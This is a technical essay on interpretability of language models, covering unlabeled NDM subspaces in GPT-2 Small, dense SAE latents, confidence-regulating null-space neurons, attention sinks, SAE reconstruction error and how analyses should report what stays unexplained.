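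A subspace like this can still have a large effect on the output. After the ninth layer, another subspace, also numbered 9, has activations that point in nearly one direction and a very large value for the end-of-text token. In the test that changes whether the repeated name came first or second, patching this subspace lowered the correct name's lead by 2.31. The next largest effect was 0.78, from a subspace with three times as many dimensions, and the third was 0.30. Huang and Hahn suggest that the subspace may hold a general signal that keeps attention heads away from part of the text. That would explain why it is hard to label, since the parts the heads avoid need not share any words or topics.

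After the tenth layer, the four unlabeled subspaces have 17% of the dimensions but 43% of the variance. In the test with years, the separate effects of all 13 subspaces add up to 45 percentage points, and these four contribute only 3.4. Most of their variance therefore has little to do with that task, although other tasks may depend on it. A few tokens could also be responsible for much of the variance. If one token in a thousand has an activation vector of length 2,000 in a subspace, it adds about 4,000 to that subspace's variance, and the two largest of these four have variances of 4,000 and 4,800.

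All six unlabeled subspaces have 32 dimensions, the smallest size that NDM allowed. Huang and Hahn labeled all 14 larger subspaces in these two layers but only four of the ten with 32 dimensions. The unlabeled subspaces are thus blocks that shared too little information with any other block for NDM to merge them, and Huang and Hahn note that they tend to be quite independent of the rest. A block that held only a fragment of a variable would share information with the block that held the remainder, so this independence suggests that the unlabeled blocks instead hold several small but complete variables, or noise.

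### Whether they hold only noise

NDM assigns every dimension to some subspace, including any that the model doesn't use, so a few blocks of leftovers would be unsurprising. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, tested a similar suspicion in Llama 2 models. He started from the unembedding, the matrix W that contains the read-out directions of all tokens, and factored it as

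W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the numbers on the diagonal of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the token scores respond to each direction. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". Some parts of the models write mainly to these directions, possibly because those parts are useless and training diverted their output to where it does little harm.

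The dark part of the residual stream contributes almost nothing directly to the token scores, but removing it can still harm predictions. When Cancedda filtered the output of one early MLP in the 13-billion-parameter model, the prediction error stayed high until the filter let through the darkest 5% of directions. Cancedda also filtered the residual stream itself, removing only directions that were dark for both the unembedding and the input embeddings. Up to somewhere between layers 20 and 25 of 40, this did more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so this part of the stream was not noise.

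The same test would work for an NDM subspace. An analyst could replace its contents at each token with those from a randomly chosen token and measure the prediction error on varied text. If the error barely changes on any kind of text, the subspace probably holds noise. If the error rises clearly and repeatably, the subspace holds more than noise. Setting the contents to zero would be a worse test for subspace 9, because it would also remove the large component that all activations share. Later layers may rely on that component even if it carries no information.

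The subspace after the ninth layer is very unlikely to be noise, given its effect of 2.31. It is still unclear whether the two subspaces after the fifth layer are noise. The only patching test there changed the previous token, and neither subspace had an effect above 0.03, but any subspace that holds something other than the previous token would give the same result.

### How a bad partition hides a variable

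NDM may have stopped before it found the best rotation. In the toy models, where the true groups are known, neighbor distances were larger when blocks mixed two groups. In the model with four groups, for example, the average distance to the nearest of about 1,000 other activations fell from 0.016 to 0.004 as the last mixed blocks separated. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn compared 12 pairs of settings that differed only in the interval between merges, where a longer interval generally means more training. Doubling the interval improved the patching score in nine pairs and lowered it in one. They did not train for longer because of the cost.

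The minimum block size could also make some subspaces hard to interpret, because it forces small variables to share a block. Huang and Hahn tried an alternative that starts with the whole space and repeatedly splits it, which can produce smaller subspaces. On the year test, it found subspaces with as few as 12 dimensions, but most of the effect was in a subspace with 162. Splitting scored 0.78, 0.55 and 0.47 on the three versions of the concentration score, compared with 0.72, 0.67 and 0.78 for merging. Splitting also took longer, and Huang and Hahn did not pursue it far enough to show whether small subspaces are easier to interpret.

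A third possible fault is the assumption that the subspaces are perpendicular. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) makes the same assumption to simplify its mathematics, but acknowledges that real features violate it. If the subspaces of two variables are not perpendicular, any perpendicular division puts part of one variable in the other's block, so the two blocks share information however the analyst rotates them. The six unlabeled subspaces share little information with the others, so this assumption is a less likely explanation for them.

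### How the reading method hides it

Even with a perfect partition, a subspace can be hard to interpret if the method used to interpret it is poor. NDM accounts for activation length when it groups dimensions, but the preimage search ignores it because it uses cosine similarity. In subspace 9, almost all stored activations are similar enough to count as matches for one another, so the search returns texts from across the collection that have nothing in common.

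The shared direction can hide the contents of the other 31 dimensions as well. Suppose each activation has a component of length 30 along the shared direction and another part of length 5 at right angles to it. If the smaller parts of two activations are themselves perpendicular, the cosine similarity is

30² / (30² + 5²) = 0.97.

The two activations easily pass the usual similarity cutoff of 0.85, although the parts that distinguish them are completely different. Even if those parts pointed in opposite directions, the similarity would be 0.95. If the distinguishing parts are perpendicular, this cutoff separates the activations only when those parts are more than 42% as long as the shared component. An analyst can avoid the problem by subtracting the shared component before searching and sorting the activations by length separately.

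A subspace can also be hard to interpret because it has too few matches. Huang and Hahn often had this problem with a subspace after the seventh layer that holds the output of induction heads, and they attributed it to the limited number of stored activations. More texts would help there, but not in subspace 9, which already has too many matches.

Matches can also be hard to interpret when the relevant text is far away. If a value depends on something 300 tokens earlier, the reader has to find what several long passages share. Huang and Hahn tried to highlight the influential tokens by calculating how much each one contributed to the similarity, but the scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token to help much.

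Some variables may not correspond to directions. Huang and Hahn note that their search relies on the linear representation hypothesis, and they cite work on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. A code like the one described earlier, which packs two features into the digits of one number, could fit into the length of subspace 9's activations, where the preimage search would miss it.

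Finally, a variable may be meaningful only inside the model. Huang and Hahn mention abstract variables that are hard to interpret from inputs. The signal to avoid part of the text would be one example. For such variables, it makes more sense to look at what the subspace affects than at the inputs. Huang and Hahn propose using the weights to find which subspaces an attention head reads from and writes to. An analyst could also patch the subspace and see which heads change their attention.

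The following tests would distinguish these faults:

| Suspected fault | What would confirm it | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation not fully trained | Longer training reduces the neighbor distances and makes the subspace readable | Several runs with different starting rotations reach equally small distances and find the same unreadable subspace |
| Block too large | NDM finds smaller, independent and readable parts inside the block | No rotation divides the block into independent parts |
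| Forced right angles | The block shares information with another under every rotation, and a method that allows slanted subspaces separates the two | The block is independent of all the others |
| Too few stored texts | A collection ten times as large gives consistent matches | There are already many matches, and they still have nothing in common |
| Length ignored | Sorting by length, or removing the shared direction, reveals a pattern | Activations of similar length and direction have nothing in common |
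| Nonlinear code | A nonlinear classifier predicts a property that a linear one misses, and changing the code changes the output accordingly | Linear classifiers do as well as nonlinear ones on every property tested |
| Variable not visible in inputs | Patching has a consistent effect on particular heads or outputs | A description of the inputs predicts the contents of the subspace on new text |

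The nonlinear classifier needs a control, because a powerful enough one can compute a property that the model never computed. Shuffling the labels and retraining the classifier would show how much it can learn by memorizing, but not whether the model uses the property, so the table also lists a change in the output as a criterion.

### Signals that are almost always on

A similar problem arises with SAEs. A latent is supposed to be active on few tokens, but some are active on 10–50% of them, and it is hard to tell from those tokens what such a latent represents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether these dense latents come from the model or from SAE training. The main similarity between dense latents and subspace 9 is that both carry a signal that is present on most tokens and varies in strength.

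In one experiment, researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new SAE again learned many dense latents. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

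If dense latents were only a by-product of training, the new SAE should have learned new ones in their place. The experiment therefore shows that they depend on a particular part of the residual stream. It doesn't show that this part is meaningful, because noise present on every token would give the same result. The control also matched the number of latents but not the variance they carry, so the two new SAEs had different amounts of activity left to represent.

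Dense latents usually come in opposite pairs. Because a latent's strength can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this with the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where w is a latent's detecting vector and v its output direction. Two exactly opposite latents have cosines of −1 and −1, so their score is 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found no such pairs. The pattern also held in GPT-2.

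An analyst who labels the two halves separately may therefore miss that they are one variable. A group of dense latents also lies close to the SAE's constant term b, which supplies the part that activations share. These latents may adjust the size of that shared part, the same quantity that varies in subspace 9.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into types with automated tests:

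| Type | What the latent follows | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4, ignoring the sign | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text in all layers |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUROC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Which of two local topics is current | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Middle layers |
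| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share it | Last layer |
| Null space | The model's uncertainty, in some cases | More than 0.2 of the detecting vector's length lies in the ten weakest read-out directions | Last layers |
| Principal component | Unknown | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One pair per layer |

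These types cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that a set of dense latents can span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own variables. Features that are nearly always active together can be mixed across latents in many ways without making the code less sparse, so the training objective does little to select the right axes. For such a set, interpreting the subspace as a whole may work better than interpreting each latent separately.

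### Position

Position is the simplest signal to test for. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, measured the component of the residual stream along each latent's output direction, and correlated it with the number of tokens since the last period, the last line break and the start of the text. These counts only approximate what the latents track. When the researchers added line breaks purely for formatting, a paragraph latent did not respond as it would to a new paragraph.

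These distances are probably useful to a model at every token, which would explain why the signals are dense. For example, predicting when a period is likely requires tracking how long the sentence has run.

Huang and Hahn found position subspaces in both layers they examined, but they use "position" to mean distance from the start of the text. Distance from the start of a sentence could easily go unnoticed in a preimage, because the retrieved tokens share no word or topic and a reader would have to count tokens to see the pattern. In subspace 9, lengths are small in the middle of split words, so position within a word is also worth testing.

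### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

The context-binding latents suggest that a direction may not have one fixed label. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some pairs of these latents stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the subject changes. In one document, one latent in a pair responded to facts about casinos and its opposite responded to the search for a buyer. In another, the same two responded to healthcare and a press conference. They work somewhat like the labels "home team" and "away team", which refer to different teams in each match.

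Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by steering. They gave the model at least the first 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active. The model then continued the document three times, once normally, once with the first latent amplified and once with the second amplified. A language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation was closer to, with "unclear" as a third option. When steering changed the judgment, the change was toward the amplified latent in 76.5% of cases for one pair and 81.5% for another. If steering had no systematic effect, about half of the changes would be toward the amplified latent.

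The researchers then had the same continuations judged against phrases from other documents. For the 11 pairs they report, the average share of unclear judgments rose from 4% to 69%.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because any continuation of a text about casinos is likely to resemble other phrases from the same text and unlikely to resemble phrases about healthcare, whether or not anyone steers the model. The direction of the changes is more informative, because both sets of phrases come from the same document. Even so, the latents might have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognize. A language model gave one of them vague labels, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when it was shown examples from several documents, but named a particular series of books when the examples came from a single document.

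Preimages from thousands of texts would be just as confusing for an NDM subspace of this kind, because each document would use the same direction for a different subject. An analyst could instead search for matches within one long document at a time. If the matches share a clear subject within each document but that subject changes between documents, the direction's meaning depends on the text. The meaning is the same across texts if one description predicts the activations in new documents as well as descriptions written separately for each document.

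### Directions the final layer barely reads

A component of the residual stream can affect the output without favoring any token. To see how, split the final activation into a part v that the unembedding reads and a part n that it ignores, at right angles to each other. Normalization divides the whole activation by its size, so, leaving out constants, the score of a token with read-out direction w is

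w·v / √(‖v‖² + ‖n‖²).

Increasing n therefore shrinks every score by the same factor. If v has length 3, adding an n of length 4 raises the total length from 3 to 5 and reduces all scores to 60% of what they were, so scores of 5 and 3 become 3 and 1.8. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of the first would fall from 88% to 77%. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities become more even, which raises the entropy of the model's predictions.

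*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small has an effective null space, made up of about a dozen of its 768 directions, where the singular values are almost zero. Writing to these directions has almost no direct effect on the logits. Some neurons in the final layer have large output weights but write almost entirely to this space. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons would be unlikely to keep theirs if they had no use.

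To test how these neurons act, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each one's activation with its average and measured how much the prediction error changed. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the divisor in the final normalization at its original value. If TE is the first change and DE the second, the share of the effect that depends on normalization is

1 − DE/TE.

Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six of the neurons that write to the null space, it removed a substantial share of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found neurons of this kind in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

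Further evidence comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which removed normalization from the GPT-2 models by gradually replacing the divisor in every normalization step with a constant while continuing to train them. Ablating each of three such neurons increased the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. The extra training may explain part of this difference, since ablation also had a weaker effect in a model that had the same training but kept its normalization. The models without normalization were also overconfident, as one would expect if they had lost a way to lower their confidence, though Baroni and colleagues think other causes probably contribute.

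Some dense latents represent the same kind of signal. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues calculated how much of each latent's detecting vector lies in the ten weakest read-out directions. A random vector would have about 0.07 of its length there, and 99.6% of latents had less than 0.2. Three-quarters of the latents above 0.2 were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

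Neither the tokens that activate these latents nor the tokens they promote make much sense. The promoted tokens are mostly ones that the model rarely saw in training. The researchers therefore tested the latents' effect on entropy by replacing the component along each latent's direction with a constant. Several latents changed the entropy far more than 50 random ones did. Freezing the normalization divisor made the change much smaller for the most influential pair. The other null-space latents hardly affected the entropy, so they presumably do something else.

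The first check on an unlabeled NDM subspace, such as subspace 9, uses only the model's weights. In GPT-2 Small, a 32-dimensional subspace contains on average 4.2% of the squared length of a random direction. If subspace 9 contains a much larger share of the dozen weakest read-out directions, it may help control confidence. Being at right angles to a few read-out directions would mean little, because most of a model's computation takes place away from them. The next step would be to replace the subspace's contents with their average, once normally and once with the final divisor frozen. If the subspace helps control confidence, the replacement should change entropy a lot, and most of that change should disappear when the divisor is frozen. If entropy doesn't change, or changes just as much with the divisor frozen, this explanation is wrong.

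### Attention sinks

The huge value for the end-of-text token suggests another candidate, attention sinks. These are the tokens, usually the first in a text, that attention heads attend to when no token is relevant. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so their role doesn't depend on meaning. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token and the size of that token's activation both rise sharply around layer 2.

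Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these very large activations through the model. One or two early steps add extreme values to a few residual coordinates, the outlier coordinates discussed earlier. The values stay there until late in the model, when other steps add nearly equal values of the opposite sign. The affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed proportions because the MLP that produces them responds to a single direction in its input. The resulting activation has a nearly constant direction and can be enormous. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the direction remains stable once the large activations appear.

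This resembles the two subspaces numbered 9 in GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues also report that the first token and end-of-text tokens have unusually high variance across their coordinates in GPT-2 models. After normalization, an activation with a component of length 2,000 is almost entirely that component, so later layers receive nearly the same vector each time.

Cancedda's experiments show that a signal for attention sinks can be essential at one token and nearly irrelevant at the rest. Removing the dark part of the residual stream caused sharp damage, but swapping it between texts at the same token position did not. Every text began with the same token, so the swap left that token's activation unchanged. Removing the dark part from the first token alone caused the damage again. A filter that kept the dark directions but removed another 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the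 average prediction error only from 2.47 to 2.74.

An analyst who swaps a subspace's contents only at ordinary tokens could mistake an attention-sink signal for noise, so the test for noise has to include the first token and the end-of-text token.

A large activation is also not enough to identify a sink. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 Medium, the first token's size fell from a peak of about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, but the share of heads that gave this token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that they could suppress either large activations or sinks without suppressing the other.

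If subspace 9 is a sink signal, its values should be largest at attention sinks, which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found at first tokens, punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the" and "of". Two results together would show that it is a sink signal: the length in subspace 9 is greatest on the tokens that receive the most attention, and removing the subspace at those tokens sends the attention elsewhere. Finding no relation between the length and the attention a token receives would rule this explanation out.

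Even a positive result would not explain the effect of patching after the ninth layer. Huang and Hahn applied that patch at the last token of the prompt, which no later token could attend to, so it must have changed what the last token itself attended to or computed. This fits their suggestion of a signal to avoid part of the text better than it fits an attention sink.

To narrow this down, an analyst could divide that subspace into its shared direction and the other 31 dimensions, then patch each part separately. If the shared direction produces most of the 2.31, the model stores the name's position in the vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores. If the other 31 dimensions produce it, the shared direction masked a variable that may be readable once that direction is removed.

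## Reporting the part that stays unexplained

Some subspaces will remain unlabeled after all of these tests. An incomplete analysis can still be useful if readers can tell how much is unexplained and whether the model depends on it. Published analyses vary widely in how much of this information they include.

### Lists with open entries

Huang and Hahn list every subspace for two layers of GPT-2 Small with its number of dimensions, and mark those they could not label "No clear conclusion". NDM's subspaces cover the whole residual stream, so a complete list has to account for all 768 dimensions. Huang and Hahn also released their rotation matrices and a website with preimages, so readers can try to label the remaining subspaces themselves.

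They also say that they deliberately picked both examples for the seventh-layer subspace that holds the output of induction heads, because these heads are often inactive and the subspace mostly reflects the current token. Measuring how often the label applies would require a random sample, since examples chosen this way only show what the label means.

The list sorts subspaces into labeled and unlabeled, so a label that fits most tokens looks the same as one that fits all of them. It also covers only two of the four layers tested, so it omits the unlabeled subspace with the largest known effect, which is after the ninth layer and affects the position of the repeated name.

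In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they interpreted only the two subspaces with the most influence on recalled knowledge. One seemed to hold knowledge about the person whose name the model is reading, and the other about someone mentioned earlier. Starting with the most influential subspaces makes sense, but they report nothing about the rest, so a reader can't tell whether those subspaces resist interpretation or nobody has examined them.

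### Error terms as nodes in a circuit

Researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents have to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. If they drop it, they are studying a model that predicts text worse than the original. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) note in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* that the loss still rises significantly when reconstructions from recent, improved SAEs replace the real activations.

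Marks and colleagues instead kept the error as a node of its own, and Arora and colleagues followed their setup when they compared SAE latents with neurons. Adding the error back to the reconstruction gives exactly the original activation, so the model's computation doesn't change. To decide whether the node belongs in a circuit, an analyst can score it in the same way as a latent. Since the error is a vector, the change in activation times the gradient becomes a dot product:

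score(ε) ≈ (ε(x) − ε(x′)) · ∂m/∂ε.

The symbols x, x′ and m mean the same as in the RelP formula. If the score exceeds the threshold, the error keeps its real value when the analyst tests the circuit. Otherwise, the analyst replaces it with its average value, as with every other unit outside the circuit.

Error nodes show at which layer and token the unexplained activity matters, but they also make a circuit look smaller than it is. A latent is a single number, while an error node in Llama 3.1 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A circuit with 95 latents and 5 error nodes has 100 nodes, but the error nodes contain 20,480 uninterpreted numbers. Circuits of MLP neurons don't need error nodes, so the comparison in which neurons matched SAE latents, if anything, favored the SAEs.

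The faithfulness score can hide the same problem. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 in the intact model and by 0 when everything is ablated. If the lead is 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. If the lead falls to 2.6 when the analyst also replaces the error nodes with their averages, the latents alone have a faithfulness of only 0.65. A report needs both scores because the first shows that the circuit contains the relevant activity, and the second shows how much of the behavior its readable part can reproduce.

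Chen and colleagues instead keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model around it with low-rank adaptation, which changes each weight matrix only by adding a product of two thin matrices. This can reduce the damage from the SAE's reconstructions, but the adapted model is no longer the one people use, so an auditor would have to check that any finding also holds in the original.

### Units left out by hand

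Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons by hand from their circuit for the question about Dallas. An appendix explains that these neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, and that because they are always active, they did not seem to provide useful information about any particular task. The appendix also identifies all 12, each in a different layer, so readers can put them back.

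This decision is sensible for a diagram of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A neuron that behaves the same way for every question can't explain why the answer is Austin rather than Sacramento. But a neuron can be active on every question and still vary in how strongly it activates. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that many latents active on a large share of tokens have a function, and warn against dismissing them as training noise.

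An analyst could easily test the reason Arora and colleagues give by replacing each excluded neuron's activation with its average over the questions. If the answers stay the same, the neuron only supplies a constant and can safely be left out of the diagram. If they change, the neuron's variation carries information that the diagram omits. RelP also scores every neuron, so a report could list the scores of the 12 neurons to show how much of the output depends on them.

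The circuit's 0.5% cutoff excludes far more units than the researchers removed by hand. A thousand neurons that each contribute 0.1% would add up to the combined score of the top five tokens, but the circuit would include none of them. As Arora and colleagues write the rule, it also keeps only positive contributions, so the circuit omits neurons that strongly lower the score. Reporting the total positive and total negative contributions below the cutoff would reveal both problems.

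The researchers chose the 23 neurons they discussed because those had clear descriptions, so we also can't infer much from them about how readable the other 234 are.

### What SAE error is made of

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the variance in a model's activations that SAEs leave unexplained, which it calls "dark matter". Leo Gao and others had found that this error shrinks as SAEs get wider but seems to level off above zero, which suggests that widening SAEs will not be enough to remove it.

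They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they used 150,000 of these to fit a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation, and tested it on the rest. This splits the error into two parts:

ε(x) = Bx + n(x).

Bx is the linear error, and n(x), the nonlinear error, is whatever the matrix cannot predict.

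Linear error arises, for example, when an SAE leaves a direction out of its reconstruction entirely. The error along that direction is then the activation's component, which a matrix can recover exactly. Nonlinear error can arise when a latent activates only when its feature is strong. Suppose a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the latent reconstructs it perfectly above 1 but is inactive below 1. The error equals the strength up to 1 and then drops to zero. The best straight-line fit of error against strength explains only 20% of the error's variance.

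Neither part of the error is random, because an SAE always makes the same error on the same activation. "Nonlinear" describes how the error depends on the activation, so a nonlinear error doesn't show that the model stores a feature nonlinearly. In the example, the feature has an ordinary direction, and the SAE causes the error.

Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this doesn't fully explain the predictability. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the similarity was only about 0.5.

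The size of the error was even easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates typically explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, including the token's identity, the activation's length and the number of active latents, did much worse in most layers.

To find out whether the two parts differ in kind, the researchers took one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. They combined this with tests on other SAEs:

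| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that a new SAE left unexplained | About 54% | About 59% |
| Accuracy of automated explanations of the new latents | About 5 percentage points higher | Lower |
| How well the activation predicts the squared length | Better | Worse |
| Change in middle layers as SAEs get wider, with equally many active latents | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
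| Loss recovered when added back to the reconstruction | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

The fourth row has the clearest practical meaning. A wider SAE appears to learn features that a narrower one left in the linear error, while the nonlinear error remains. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error does. If the trends continue, even a very wide SAE would leave some linear error, perhaps because certain subspaces are hard for SAEs to learn.

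The differences in the first two rows are small and come from a single SAE. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so the linear error doesn't consist only of missing features that a larger dictionary would capture. The last row shows that an analyst can't dismiss the nonlinear error as harmless.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower but more accurate method of choosing the active latents lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The second attempt used SAE reconstructions of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream one layer earlier to predict the error. These reconstructions explained 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total. An analyst could therefore trace a small part of an error node in a circuit back to known latents.

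If most of the SAE's error is linear, the analyst can apply PCA to Bx to find the directions that the SAE neglects, and interpret them as a subspace. If most of it is nonlinear, training a wider SAE of the same type will probably not help much. The analyst should then look for faults in how the SAE chooses its latents before concluding that the model uses a nonlinear code.

Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a single constant, though the predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. An average error can therefore hide passages that stay poorly explained at every size. An auditor who cares about one kind of text, such as requests for malware, learns more from the error on that text than from the average.

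### A separate path for dense content

Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a small additional path for content that is active on most tokens. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, built and tested one. In the notation used earlier, with b as a constant, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = UVᵀx + Σⱼ fⱼ(x)vⱼ + b.

U and V each have r columns, so the first term can pass on only r numbers per token, but it has no sparsity penalty. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Deng and colleagues used r = 24, about 1% of the model's 2,304 residual dimensions. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The remaining latents were also better than those of standard SAEs with the same sparsity at detecting known properties of text and at changing one property without affecting others.

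The fall in dense latents partly follows from the design, because the new path is an easier way to reconstruct dense content. The improvement in the other latents is better evidence that some content fits poorly into a sparse dictionary.

The path mainly captured the directions of greatest variance and the outlier coordinates. Deng and colleagues then measured how much removing different parts of the activation increased the next-token loss:

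| What they removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| The component captured by the dense path | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the component | 2.9 times |

Deng and colleagues describe the first two subspaces as geometrically almost identical, yet removing one did far more damage than removing the other. An analyst who reports "the top principal components" in place of the dense component could therefore badly underestimate the dense component's importance. The last row suggests that a sparse dictionary spreads this content over so many latents that removing hundreds of them leaves much of it in place.

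The dense component also carries information about topic. Removing it reduced a classifier's accuracy at sorting questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related latents made almost no difference. If the classifier was trained on intact activations, part of this drop could come from the large change in its input, so retraining it after the removal would better test whether the information is gone.

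Deng and colleagues call the component a "computational scaffold". The name conveys its importance but doesn't identify what the component's 24 dimensions represent, which might include attention-sink signals, topic and position. The dense path separates the part that is hard to interpret from the rest and gives it a definite size. Researchers might then describe only the cleaner dictionary, so they should report any score for the sparse latents with the rank of the dense path and the effect of removing what it carries.

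Released tools already contain paths that bypass the latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces a public collection of SAEs and transcoders, recommends transcoders with affine skip connections for circuit analysis. A skip connection adds a linear function of the MLP's input directly to the predicted output, and that function need not be low-rank. A circuit diagram that shows only the transcoder's latents omits everything that passes through the skip connection.

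### What a reconstruction can miss

An auditor might accept a few percent of unexplained variance if it held nothing relevant. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether it holds anything relevant to membership inference, the task of determining whether a given document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The study split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, then trained a separate detector on each part.

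In controlled experiments with Pythia models, detection was weaker when it used the reconstruction, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Differences in activation length, text length and word use did not explain the result, nor did a control with shuffled labels.

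The reconstruction error matters for methods that try to remove information by switching off latents. Someone could ablate every latent connected with a private document, find no trace of it in the dictionary, and report that the information was gone, while a detector trained on the error might still identify the document as training data.

The result shows that the evidence is present, but not that the model uses it or could reproduce the document. It also concerns only one type of evidence, and a separate test would be needed to check the error for signs of deception, for example. For fine-tuning data, a useful next step would be training separate detectors on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. If the signal is in the linear part, an analyst could look for the directions that carry it.

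### A report on GPT-2's fifth layer

The inventory of the fifth layer is a good case for working out what to report. Subspaces 9 and 10 have no label and contain 32 dimensions each, so 64 of 768 dimensions, or 8.3%, remain unlabeled. This does not mean that 91.7% of the layer's activity is explained. Dimensions, variance and causal effect can give very different shares, as the unlabeled subspaces in three layers show:

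| Share of the layer's total | Fifth layer, subspaces 9 and 10 | Ninth layer, subspace 9 | Tenth layer, subspaces 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| Variance | Not reported | Not reported | 43% |
| Patching effects, added up | Less than 2% | At least 38% | 7.6% |
| Information changed in the patching test | Previous token | Position of the repeated name | Starting year |

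The ninth-layer column covers only the one subspace discussed earlier, because Huang and Hahn did not publish a full inventory for that layer.

Two of the effect shares are limits calculated from the largest reported values. In the fifth layer, the two unlabeled subspaces had effects of at most 0.03 each, compared with 3.60 for the previous-token subspace. Their combined share is therefore at most 0.06/3.66, or about 1.6%, assuming that no effect was negative. The ninth layer has 12 subspaces, with effects of 2.31 for the unlabeled one, 0.78 for another, and at most 0.30 for each of the remaining ten. The total is at most 6.09, so the unlabeled subspace's share is at least about 38%.

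The fifth layer's unlabeled subspaces could account for much more than 8.3% of its variance. Huang and Hahn report the variances of blocks of unrotated coordinates in this layer, which add up to about 11,300, and a rotation doesn't change the total. If one token in a thousand were an end-of-text token, these tokens would add about 4,000 to the variance of subspace 9, which is 35% of the total. The unlabeled share would then depend heavily on how many documents the sample contained, so an analyst should calculate it both with and without these tokens.

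A direction can account for a large share of the variance but have little effect on the loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split each latent's contribution into a part along the direction of greatest variance and a part at right angles to it. For the 50 most influential latents in GPT-2, removing the contributions one at a time increased the loss by a total of 4.834 nats per prediction (a nat is the standard unit of this loss). Removing only the parts along the direction of greatest variance increased the loss by 0.055 nats, about 1% as much.

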